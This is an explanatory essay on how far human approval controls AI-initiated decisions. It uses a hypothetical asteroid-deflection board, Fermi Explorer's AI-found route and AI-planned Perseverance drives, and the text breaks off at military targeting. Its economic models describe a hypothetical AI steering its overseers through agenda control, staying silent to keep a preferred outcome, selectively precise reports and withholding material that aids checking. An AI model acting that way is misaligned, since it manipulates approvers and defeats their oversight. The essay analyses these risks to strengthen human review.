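# Human authority over AI-initiated decisions: when an AI proposes a mission launch and a human body approves it

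## The case: an AI proposes a launch and a board approves it

Many organisations now let AI systems monitor data, rank options and recommend actions, but leave final approval to people. The usual justification is that whoever can refuse is still in charge. The question of human authority over AI-initiated decisions is how far that holds when the system also raises the matter, does the analysis and writes the list of choices. Economists, psychologists, voting theorists and lawyers have each studied parts of this question. Space missions are a good test because they have a visible moment of commitment, the launch, after which people can no longer refuse and can often do little else.

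### A constructed case

This case is hypothetical. An AI system that monitors asteroid tracking data around the clock calculates that a recently discovered object has a serious chance of striking the Earth. It concludes that a deflection mission should launch within a 30-day window and sends a board of seven people three options: one spacecraft that rams the asteroid, two such spacecraft, or a scout followed by a ramming spacecraft. The board meets once, asks questions and approves one of the options.

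"The board" here means the approving body, the group whose consent the launch formally requires. Between the tracking data and the rocket there are six steps:

1. **Initiation**, the act that turns a state of the world into a question somebody must answer. The AI system acts here, by sending the alert. Until then the board had nothing before it.
2. **Analysis.** The AI system works out the orbit, the probability of impact and the size of the push the asteroid needs.
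3. **Options.** The AI system drafts the three plans. All of them launch inside the window, and waiting for another month of observations is not on the list.
4. **Review.** The board acts for the first time, in one meeting, on material that the system prepared.
5. **Vote.** The board acts alone.
6. **Launch or recall.** Engineers launch on the board's authority. The board could later order the craft off its course, but the news that would justify a recall would probably come from the same AI system.

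We can learn little about who has authority over the launch by counting steps. The system performs three of the six steps alone, but the board would undo all that work by refusing at the fifth, if it could really bring itself to refuse.

### What "a human approved it" leaves open

Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A managing director who signs whatever the finance department gives her has formal authority but little real authority.

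In the constructed case, the board has full formal authority, since nothing launches without its vote. How much real authority it has is unknown, and the minutes will not show it. A rubber stamp is an approval that the board would have given whatever the merits of the proposal, so the test is what the board would have done with a worse one. Suppose two boards receive the same sound plan, discuss it for three hours and approve it seven to none. Both can truthfully say that humans approved the mission, but only one would have refused if the orbit had rested on two nights of bad observations.

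A long run of approvals proves less than it seems to, because a board that receives only good proposals should approve them all.

Real authority can also be split. The board might fully control which of the three plans flies but have almost no control over whether anything flies this month. Other people may hold some of the control the board lacks, so it can be as careless to say "the AI decided" as to say "a human approved it". For example, whoever set the impact probability at which the system raises an alarm shaped this decision before any board member had heard of the asteroid.

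The same issues arise outside asteroid missions. Officers approve strikes on targets that the Pentagon's Maven software has helped to find, and the law has its own tests for when an approval counts as a decision. But two recent space projects share parts of the hypothetical case, and the public record is detailed enough to show who did what.

### Fermi Explorer

On 1 September 2026 a non-profit group from the Seattle area announced Fermi Explorer, a plan to send a small spacecraft towards Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, on a journey of about 80,000 years. The goal came from a conversation between two people. Philip Johnston, the group's president and co-founder, recalled in Payload's *Fermi Explorer Wants to Reach Another Star for $15M* that another company founder had told him at a conference about a plan to spend $1 billion on an interstellar probe. Johnston replied that $10 million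 or $15 million would be enough, depending on how long one was willing to wait, and then looked for proof.

The team settled on four objectives, listed on Fermi Explorer's website. The craft should get at least 99% of the way to Alpha Centauri within 80,000 years, carry at least one kilogram of payload in a ten-centimetre cube, launch before the end of 2029, and cost less than $15 million to design, build, launch and operate. According to a statement quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026), the team treats these as fixed and everything else, including propulsion and mission profile, as open.

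The route came from an AI system. Johnston told Payload that his team had worked on the design for three months and used a billion tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so the team was already relying on AI. It then turned to Physical Superintelligence (PSI), an AI physics laboratory. PSI's system used ten billion tokens in a week and produced a trajectory that combined known manoeuvres in a way the team had not considered, as Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review (quoted by Centauri Dreams).

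A solar-powered craft loses electricity as it moves away from the Sun, and on a plain outward spiral it runs short of power before it reaches the necessary speed. PSI's system proposed going inwards first. The craft brakes into an elongated orbit whose closest point to the Sun is about 0.42 of the Earth's distance, then fires its thruster around that point on each pass. The panels collect several times as much light there, and the craft is moving at its fastest. Its speed matters because a burst that raises it from v to v + Δv adds vΔv + Δv²/2 of kinetic energy per kilogram, so the same burst adds more energy when the craft is already moving faster. After about 12 years of these passes, the craft leaves the solar system at roughly 24 kilometres per second.

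PSI's analysis changed more than the route. *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes the original brief as a craft of about 100 kilograms that would share a rocket into low Earth orbit. The craft came out too heavy on every trajectory PSI found. PSI recommended starting instead from a geostationary transfer orbit, a long ellipse that reaches much further out, which cuts the change of speed needed to escape the Earth from about 7.6 to 4.24 kilometres per second. PSI also tested a requirement of $10 million and estimated conventional costs at $15.7 million to $16.6 million. Two months later, the public target was $15 million. It is unclear whether the estimate moved the target, though it would be ordinary if it had. The division between people choosing the goal and the machine finding the way is blurred, because whoever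 calculates what is affordable has some influence over which goal people choose.

PSI's technical report, dated July 2026, carries a notice, quoted by Centauri Dreams, that it "did not undergo comprehensive human peer review". PSI says its AI system produced the analyses, simulations and verification from end to end, under "staged independent audit". The Brighter Side of News reports that those audits were computational. PSI's co-founder Matt Pines said in Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) that the company's verifiers aim to catch the AI when it is "extremely confident and completely wrong". But PSI has a stake in what those checks find, because it is the mission's "founding technical partner", according to Scientific Computing World's *Physical Superintelligence launches AI-native physics lab*.

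The other checks are hard to weigh. The Fermi team has published its own mission analysis, which agrees almost completely with PSI's but also cross-references it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a fresh calculation would be. Johnston told Payload that the team had "validated with the NASA guys" the new manoeuvre. That may well be true, but a founder's remark to a trade publication is much less reliable than a signed review.

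In the team's favour, a trajectory is far easier to check than to find. Anyone can download PSI's report, and any competent group that knows when and in which direction the engine fires can compute where the craft will end up. But PSI says the 2029 date depends on hardware tests, covering the propulsion and the craft's behaviour in the heat, that nobody has completed.

Fermi Explorer also has a board, but its members are advisers. GeekWire lists Rob Meyerson, a former president of the rocket company Blue Origin; Jeff Thornburg, who once led propulsion engineering at SpaceX; the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross; and several other space executives and engineers. They have the expertise to find fault with a trajectory, but they lack the formal authority of the board in the constructed case, which must consent before the launch can go ahead. Wissner-Gross is also connected to the side he advises.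 He announced in *Physical Superintelligence*, a post in his newsletter The Innermost Loop, that he had helped to found PSI.

So far the founders have approved the objectives and taken PSI's manoeuvre as their working plan, but the decisions that commit anyone to a launch are still ahead. Payload reported one manufacturer's proposal for under $15 million, and Johnston told GeekWire of more than one credible bid, but the group had not chosen a builder when Clubic's *Une IA trouve une nouvelle route vers Alpha du Centaure* appeared in September. As of 25 September the spacecraft did not exist, as the astronomer Phil Plait noted in *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*. The money has to come from donors. Expert panels will choose the scientific and artistic payloads, and the programme manager, Garrett Jameson, will choose the vendors.

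Johnston has been firm about the last of them. "There will not be a no-go," he told GeekWire. Perhaps this is just how people talk when they are raising money. Taken literally, it means the launch decision has only one possible answer, which makes it a rubber stamp, and the pressure to approve comes from a human founder, not an AI system.

The sixth step also looks odd here. The team is prepared to lose radio contact after the first year to save weight, though the passes around the Sun go on for about 12 years. For most of its working life, the craft would be firing its engine with nobody able to call it back. Clubic correctly stresses that the project does not hand the controls to PSI's AI, which solved the route in advance, but the project does not give them to a person either.

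### Perseverance, 8 and 10 December 2025

The second project was much smaller and took only days. NASA's Perseverance rover has been on Mars since 2021. Radio signals take about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer it live. For 28 years, over several missions, human drivers have studied the terrain and laid out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, for the rovers to follow by themselves. For two drives in December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, gave that job to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic.

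JPL's engineers set the task and gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised it. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending them, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

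According to JPL's announcement, the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers made minor changes when they reviewed the plans. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. This seems to conflict with JPL's statement, which Kuthunur repeats in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, that the AI worked from the same images and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific, and the company has little reason to invent a correction to the work of a model it sells.

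That small edit is better evidence of real authority than a signature would be. Somebody compared the route with the ground and improved it in one place, and the rover drove the changed version. But the evidence comes from two drives in a demonstration that everyone involved was watching closely, so it doesn't show how carefully a driver would check the two-hundredth route after 199 good ones. The engineers expect the method to halve their planning time, and it will matter how much checking they still do.

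### Who set the goal, and who could check the work

In both projects, people set the goal before they turned to an AI system. JPL wanted its rover to cross a few hundred metres of rocky ground, and Johnston wanted to send a spacecraft to another star. Neither is therefore an example of a machine initiating a decision, as the constructed case is. Johnston could judge PSI's route against a goal he already had. The constructed board learns from one message that there is a problem, that it is urgent, and what the remedies are. It has no earlier goal of its own to judge the options by, unless it wrote one down before the alert came.

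The rover drivers could check the AI's work much more easily than Johnston's team could. They had always planned the rover's routes themselves, so they knew how to do Claude's job. They also had a simulator they used every day and photographs Claude had never seen, and they would learn within days whether the route was any good. Johnston's team called in PSI because it was stuck, so it had no route of its own to compare with PSI's answer. The first full test of that answer would come around 2043, if the launch happens on time, when the team would see whether the craft leaves the solar system at the right speed and in the right direction.

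The board in the constructed case is in some ways worse placed than either, because a deflection either works or fails and the board cannot practice on another asteroid first. It does have up to 30 days, enough time for an observatory to take new measurements that the AI system has not used. These would be the closest equivalent the board could have to the drivers' photographs from the ground. But if the board meets only once and votes at that meeting, it would have to order the measurements beforehand.

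## Who raises the question and draws up the options

In the constructed case, the board can order new measurements only after the AI system tells it about the asteroid. The system also decides what the board will vote on. Political scientists call this agenda power, the influence gained by choosing which questions and options reach the approvers. A board can lose much of its influence this way while keeping all of its formal authority.

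### What never reaches the board

The idea comes from a debate about power in American cities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by asking who got proposals adopted in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that studying decisions misses another kind of power. People also have power when they can limit public debate to safe subjects, so that a proposal that would hurt them never comes up for a vote.

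Suppose the AI system in the constructed case is tracking two dangerous asteroids and flags only one, because few telescopes have observed the other. The board could ask hard questions about the flagged asteroid, order its own measurements and choose the best plan. Its minutes would record a careful review but would not mention the other asteroid. The board's right to refuse a proposal would not help, because the system proposed nothing about that asteroid.

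Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that nobody had made this idea useful for analysis. One of his objections was that it does not distinguish matters that somebody covertly keeps off the agenda from matters that an institution's ordinary habits leave out. It is easy to confuse the two with AI systems as well. The second asteroid might go unreported because a manager wanted to save telescope time, because the training data contained few objects like it, or because of a mistake. The board would know equally little in each case, but different people would have to fix the problem.

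In one respect the problem is easier with a machine. A researcher cannot get a list of the subjects a city council never discussed, but a monitoring system can log every object it examined and why it raised no alarm. Somebody can then check a sample for objects the board should have heard about. The log would still omit objects the system never looked for.

### An alarm that people set beforehand

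How much the board should worry when the system raises no alert depends on what triggers an alert. People can set a threshold in advance or let the system judge what deserves attention.

When a telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two international bodies had already agreed years earlier on a fixed threshold for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together the people who observe asteroids and calculate their orbits, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that would plan a deflection. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) describes the purpose as agreeing which situations are credible threats that deserve more than routine attention. Under the agreed rule, IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more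 than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.

On 29 January 2025 IAWN sent its first warning under that rule. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% probability of impact and a likely size of 40 to 90 metres. No asteroid had met the criteria before, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

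Orbit software at NASA, the European Space Agency and a service called NEODyS calculated the probability. Once it crossed a threshold that people had set, human committees, not an AI, decided what to do. SMPAG met two days after the warning. Its own threshold for becoming active is a probability above 1% and a size above 50 metres, but the estimated size ranged from below 50 metres to above it, so members still had to use their judgement. They concluded that it was too early for immediate action. SMPAG later decided that recommending particular missions would also be premature, and planned to review the case around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. According to a meeting summary (IAWN, 2025), IAWN's steering committee decided that it would next notify governments if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the observing season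 ended.

The probability reached 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, or one in 26,000, and IAWN closed the matter on 24 February with its *Final Notification* (2025). Asteroid impact probabilities often rise and then collapse. New observations shrink the region through which the object might pass, and while the Earth is still inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability rises. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing. The January notice had warned that the probability could rise or fall, and that a fall was more likely.

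The 2024 YR4 episode in 2025 took 26 days from first warning to all-clear. People chose to wait, and they were right. The board in the constructed case has a 30-day window, and its list of plans does not include waiting. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2024 YR4 was almost eight years from its possible impact and a month's delay did very little harm. The constructed board may not have a month to spare, but its only evidence for that is the AI system's analysis, which arrives in the same message as the alarm. In 2025, by contrast, one body gave the warning and another considered whether it called for a mission.

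A fixed threshold also makes the absence of a warning informative. If IAWN has issued no warning, and its members have calculated correctly, then no known asteroid above 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. If an AI system raises alarms on its own judgement, the absence of an alarm means only that it found nothing worth raising, and the board may not know what standard it used. Outsiders can also check a threshold much more easily than a judgement that something "deserved attention", because anyone with the observations can recalculate the probability and see whether it is above 1%.

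The drawback is that the rule is crude. Under it, an 11-metre rock with a 1.1% chance of impact triggers a warning and a 500-metre asteroid with a 0.9% chance does not, although the larger one would do far more damage. A rule that weighed both size and probability would rank them sensibly. Astronomers can accept a crude rule because they can still alert people to the 500-metre object themselves. If only software is watching, somebody has to decide whether it may do the same. If it may, the board again relies on the system's judgement for everything below the threshold.

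The constructed case mixes the two arrangements. People set the impact probability at which the system raises its alarm, but they set no rule for the rest of the message, which recommends a launch and lists the plans.

### The worse refusal is, the more the proposer gets

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that whoever controls which alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how large this effect is in one simple arrangement, American school budgets, where officials propose a figure and local voters can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed that the result depends heavily on the reversion outcome, which is what happens if the approvers refuse or do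 nothing.

The model is easy to apply to the constructed case if we consider only the number of spacecraft that ram the asteroid. Suppose refusal means 0 spacecraft, the board thinks 3 would be best, and the AI system's scoring rule gives its highest score to 8. We also treat the board for now as one person with symmetric preferences, who dislikes one spacecraft too many as much as one too few.

Refusal leaves the board 3 away from its ideal. It will therefore accept any number x that is no further away than that:

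|x − 3| ≤ |0 − 3|, so x can be anything from 0 to 6.

If the system can predict this, it proposes 6. The board votes freely, but 6 is exactly as far from what it wants as no mission, so it is indifferent between approving and refusing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters approve in a tie, so the board approves. If voters refused in a tie, the system would propose 5.

If all seven members have these preferences, they will unanimously approve six spacecraft, although they would all rather send three, four or five. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of replacing an old bridge, voters likewise approve a new bridge that they all consider too expensive if the old one is bad enough. A unanimous vote therefore shows that the members preferred the proposal to the alternative, which may have been very bad.

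Now suppose a standing order launches 2 spacecraft if the board refuses. That is only 1 away from the board's ideal of 3, so the board accepts nothing above 4, and the system proposes 4. More generally, if refusal leads to r spacecraft and r is below 3, the system can get 6 − r approved. The closer r is to the board's ideal, the less the system can exceed that ideal.

Romer and Rosenthal noticed that, oddly, voters can be better off when officials are allowed to raise some tax money without asking them, because the officials can no longer threaten to close the schools. Similarly, the board might gain by letting two spacecraft fly without its approval. It would give up its vote on the small mission but end up with four spacecraft instead of six.

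Assuming symmetric preferences also somewhat overstates the board's control. With an asteroid on the way, most people would worry more about sending too few spacecraft than too many. If each missing spacecraft counts twice as much as each surplus one, refusing and sending 0 is as bad for the board as sending 6 too many, so it will accept up to 9. The system can then get approval for the 8 that its scoring rule favours.

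| Spacecraft launched if the board refuses | System's proposal, symmetric preferences | System's proposal, if each missing spacecraft counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The board in the constructed case has three plans to choose from, but this may leave it no better off than accepting or rejecting a single proposal. If the system drafts the whole list, it can offer 6, 7 and 8 spacecraft. The board then picks 6, which it would have accepted as the only proposal, and the minutes record that it considered three options. A longer list helps only if it includes something the board prefers to the proposal it would otherwise have had to accept.

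In the model, the right to amend removes the system's advantage completely. A member moves to replace 6 with 3, the others agree, and the board gets its ideal. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the proposer's power to its monopoly on proposals, so anyone else who can propose a plan weakens that power. In real planetary defence, agencies share the drafting. SMPAG's *Meeting #23 (Oct 2024)* (2024) reports that, in an exercise about a hypothetical asteroid, its agencies met every week from August 2024 and divided the work into packages that included mission analysis, spacecraft design and costs. Independently drafted options would similarly keep the system from being the constructed board's only source of plans.

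It is easy to give a board the right to amend a proposal, but its members need knowledge to use that right. A member who proposes three spacecraft must know whether three would push the asteroid far enough, and if only the AI system can work that out, the board has to ask it for help with the amendment. The short window makes amending the proposal even harder.

The right to amend also doesn't help the board if the system never submits a proposal. Suppose a standing programme will launch 5 spacecraft unless the board intervenes. The board would prefer 3 and would amend any proposal to 3. A system whose scoring rule favours 8 gets a better score by never raising the matter, because 5 will then fly instead of 3. Bachrach and Baratz's worry therefore applies even when the board has full control over everything that reaches it.

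Romer and Rosenthal's model favours the proposer by assuming that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. An AI system that guessed wrong and asked for 7 would get nothing, so a system unsure what the board will accept should ask for less. The model also favours the proposer by allowing only one vote. A board that could refuse and wait for a second offer would have more bargaining power, though a 30-day window leaves little time for that.

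The 1978 paper is also theoretical. When it was published, Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test in Oregon, where the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on its 1916 budget. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have been spending more in the 1970s than otherwise similar districts, because their voters faced a worse fallback. The direction of the effect is plausible even without the test, since few people bargain well when they would be much worse off without a deal, but the exact figure of 6 spacecraft is much less trustworthy.

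### Truthful reports that still win approval

Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what they will get from each choice, but the constructed board doesn't know whether a mission is necessary and has to judge from the system's reports. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far a sender can influence a careful decision-maker without lying. In the paper's example, the sender is a prosecutor who gains from every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and must report the results in full to a judge.

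In a hypothetical mission launch, the AI system has the prosecutor's role and the board has the judge's. Of every 100 alarms like this one, 30 call for a mission. The board knows this, so before it reads any report it puts the probability that the mission is needed at 0.3. It approves if the probability is 0.5 or more. The system's scoring rule rewards it for every approval.

If the system reports nothing, the board's probability that a mission is needed stays at 0.3, and it always refuses. If the system reports everything, the board approves the 30 missions that are needed. The system can get more missions approved by choosing a less precise test, one that returns "launch" in every case where the mission is needed and in 3/7 of the cases where it isn't, and "no launch" otherwise. The system runs this test and passes on the result unchanged.

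The board then receives 60 "launch" reports: 30 from the cases where a mission is needed, and another 30 from the rest, because 3/7 of 70 is 30. It knows how the test works, so it knows that only half of these missions are needed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its belief after a "launch" report is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, and the board approves all 60. It approves twice as many missions as are needed, and it does so knowingly.

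Reading the reports does not make the board right more often. It decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, by approving the 30 missions that are needed and refusing 40 of the 70 that are not. It would also have been right 70 times if it had refused every mission without reading the reports. With full reports, it would have been right every time.

The effect of selective reporting depends on how strict the board is. If the board initially puts the probability of an impact at p and approves a mission at a higher probability t, the system can win approval in a share p/t of all cases. With p at 0.3, that share is 37.5% if the board requires 0.8 and 60% if it requires 0.5. For asteroids, even 0.5 is probably far too strict, because it implies that a wasted mission would be as bad as a missed impact. A board that feared an impact much more might approve at 0.1, in which case it would need no persuading.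 Selective reporting matters more where a needless mission would itself do serious harm, as a military strike would.

The result also requires a reporting rule that the board knows and that the system cannot change once it has seen the answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples of such commitments, including medical trials in which researchers must register the design before they enrol any patients. An organisation could similarly freeze and publish the rule by which its AI system recommends a launch. A board briefed by a general-purpose language model may have no such rule to examine.

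The 60% figure depends on the commitment. If the system could send "launch" whatever it found, a careful board would realise that the word carried no information and refuse all 100 missions, while a trusting board that took every "launch" as proof would approve all 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gets the sender a better result than their arrangement, as long as the receiver understands how the reports are produced and reasons correctly. Real boards can be more gullible or more suspicious than that.

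In the example, the board also has no other source of information. Suppose it asks an observatory for a separate check, which is right 80% of the time. After a "launch" report, the board puts the probability that launching is correct at exactly 0.5. If the observatory disagrees, that probability falls to 0.2 and the board refuses. If the system keeps the same reporting rule, approvals fall from 60 to 30 out of 100, and the board decides correctly 88 times out of 100, up from 70.

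A system that knew about the observatory could choose a different rule and win about 43 approvals in 100, but the board would approve 38 based on the observatory's assessment alone. Selective reporting now gains the system about 5 approvals, down from 60. For this to work, the observatory must be independent and the board must consult it before the vote, but the observatory doesn't have to be very good.

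### Where the tilt comes from

Neither model shows that an AI has aims of its own. The system that "prefers" eight spacecraft may have a scoring rule that gives eight the highest score. Its designers could reasonably have decided that a failed deflection is a thousand times worse than a wasted rocket. The preference could also come from training. If the people who rated the system's practice briefings gave higher marks to confident calls for action, it may have learned to produce them without anyone intending that. Romer and Rosenthal similarly noted that a school superintendent who asks for the largest budget he can get may sincerely believe that the money will do the community good.

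The board also couldn't tell from the pattern of reports whether a rule was built to win approvals or to avoid disasters. The test in the persuasion example never misses a needed mission but gives many false alarms. A cautious engineer would build an alarm in much the same way, such as a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast. In either case, the board needs to know the false alarm rate.

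The tilt can enter even earlier, when somebody defines the terms. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, when the system helps to define what the decision is about. Ji mostly discusses choices about careers and lives, but the argument applies here too. In the persuasion example, a mission simply was or wasn't "needed", but in practice somebody has to decide what probability of impact, and how much damage, makes it so. If the system defines a mission as needed whenever the probability of impact is above one in a thousand, it can truthfully report that one is needed, and a board that would have set the threshold at one in twenty may never learn that it disagrees with the system's definition.

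### What experiments have found

An AI system can widen the range of options as well as narrow it. PSI's system gave the Fermi Explorer team a route the team had not considered. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that human oversight can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation, but they also note that AI advice can show people alternatives they would otherwise have missed. Their article sets out a research programme, and they say that nobody yet knows how often people hand over their decisions in this way.

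*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,305 participants in total, that tested whether people act differently when told that an AI system has predicted what they will do. Most of the studies used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction and choice. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

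In one study, 41% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had determined what was in the box. In a larger study, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and about 15% with a random device. The effect faded slowly in another study, where the AI wrongly predicted "both boxes" for participants who kept taking only Box B. About 31% of the group still took only Box B in the fifth and final round.

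No AI had predicted anything, but the participants' belief that one had was enough to affect their choice, even though they had no information about its accuracy. Their choice to take only Box B can be defended, because if the AI is good at predicting you, taking only Box B is evidence that the $3 is there. But on that reasoning, leaving the dollar pays on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and in the larger study the participants' average estimate was about 62%.

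Naito and Shirado's finding applies less directly to the constructed board than the paper's title suggests. They tested predictions about participants' own behaviour, whereas a list of deflection plans does not predict what the board will do. The effect might appear if the briefing included a forecast that the board would approve. Predictions from human experts also produce the effect, so replacing the board's AI system with a famous astronomer would not avoid the problem. In everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time after an AI's prediction and 37% after a human expert's, compared with 11% when there was no prediction.

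Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite more direct evidence that AI systems argue well. In controlled trials, language models could be at least as persuasive as humans at changing people's stated positions. Seven board members differ from the participants in such trials because they have a technical briefing and can argue with one another before they vote. But if one member opposes the launch and the AI system answers questions at the meeting, we shouldn't assume that the member will be more persuasive than the system.

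## Analysis that the approvers cannot repeat

Suppose the AI system in the constructed case drafts a fair list of options and reports everything it has found. The board still can't work out the asteroid's orbit itself, so it has to decide how much of the analysis to trust. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole model this choice in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Their model explains how someone with no right to decide can end up deciding, and why the person who holds that right may welcome this.

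### When deferring makes sense

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who studies possible projects and recommends one. In the constructed case, the board is the principal and the AI system is the agent. At the start, neither knows what any project is worth. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E, the agent does so with probability e, and each otherwise learns nothing. Each can raise its own probability by working harder.

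A board that learns the value of each possible plan picks its own favourite, whatever the AI system recommends. If only the system has learned the values, the board accepts the system's favourite. If neither has, no plan goes ahead, because some are bad enough that nobody would pick one without knowing its value.

If E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the board chooses on its own knowledge in 20% of cases. The AI system's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, nobody knows enough to act. The board therefore has real authority in only one case out of five, although it has formal authority in all of them.

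Whether this is bad for the board depends on how closely the system's aims match its own. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number α, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the agent's favourite project is also the principal's, and any other project the agent might favour is worth nothing to her. If the board's best plan is worth B, then before any cost of checking the board can expect

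EB + (1 − E)eαB.

This comes to 0.2B + 0.648B, or about 0.85B, when α is 0.9, and 0.56B when α is 0.5. A board that refused every plan it had not understood itself would get 0.2B. The board therefore does better by deferring, even when half the plans it accepts on trust turn out to be worthless.

The basic model assumes that a recommendation can be worthless but can't leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. That roughly fits a needless deflection mission, which wastes a rocket, but not a missile strike on the wrong building. If we extend the model so that an unsuitable plan harms the approvers by L, approvers who know nothing themselves should accept only when αB > (1 − α)L, or equivalently when α > L/(B + L). So α must be above 0.5 if a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, and above 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm.

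Even an ignorant board has some power in such cases. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that when one of the projects would do harm, the principal can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. This works only if she can easily verify the evidence. A board could confirm that an observatory took a particular picture of the asteroid, but it would struggle to confirm a neural network's estimate.

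### Better analysis, less checking

E is partly the board's own choice, because the board decides how hard to check. If it learns the answer it gets B, and if it doesn't it can still expect αeB from the system's recommendation. The gain from learning is the difference, and the board should keep checking until the cost of a little more checking equals that gain:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the marginal cost of raising E. As the system gets better, e rises, the left side shrinks and the board checks less.

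For example, suppose that α is 0.9 and that checking lowers the board's payoff by 0.475B × E², with 0.475 chosen so that the board picks E = 0.2 when e is 0.9.

| Chance that the AI system knows the answer (e) | Board decides on its own knowledge (E) | AI system's choice prevails | Nobody knows enough | Board's expected payoff after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.61B |
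| 0.7 | 39% | 43% | 18% | 0.70B |
| 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0.83B |
| 0.99 | 11% | 88% | 1% | 0.90B |

With each row down the table, the board has less control and gets better results. At least on these assumptions, a board in the bottom row would waste its time if it checked as much as the board in the top row.

The board should check more if it trusts the system's aims less. With e still at 0.9, a fall in α from 0.9 to 0.5 raises E from 20% to 58%. But the board can act only on its belief about α. If the scoring rule favours large missions and nobody has told the board, it will keep checking in 20% of cases.

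E depends on the length of the system's analysis as well as its quality. If the analysis becomes so long that the same amount of checking takes twice as much effort, E falls from 20% to 10%. If e also rises to 0.99, E falls below 6%.

Longer analysis need not be harder to check. For example, a competent group can test Fermi Explorer's route without repeating the search that found it. A proposer can also hand over material that makes checking easier, but may have little incentive to do so. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who learns what the options are worth gets his own way unless his boss learns it too. He therefore gains from a well-informed boss only if the chance that her favourite suits him is greater than e, the chance that he learns what the options are worth. If e is 0.9, their aims must match very closely. An AI system could also end up withholding material that helps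 a board check its proposals if its training rewarded it whenever a board adopted its first choice.

In the model, a boss may also do better by interfering less, because an employee who is often overruled stops looking hard for good projects. This reason for restraint mostly disappears with an AI system, which will usually run the same analysis however often the board rejects the result. The board can therefore check as much as its resources allow without making the system's analysis worse.

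How thoroughly a board can check proposals depends on its time and workload. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less thoroughly when a decision is more urgent, and that she approves without looking if she trusts the agent enough. They also consider a principal with many subordinates, for whom the effort of checking depends on the total amount she does. In the numerical example, a board that would check one proposal with E = 0.2 would check each of ten proposals with E = 0.02. Sharing the work among several principals may not solve this, because each can hope that a colleague is doing it.

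The board in the constructed case has one proposal and up to 30 days, while American officers choosing targets in Iran in February 2026 had far more proposals and much less time.

### From target database to strike order

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day.

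Shashank Joshi of The Economist has described how the American military normally turns information into strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* and a longer article, Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, both summarise his account:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
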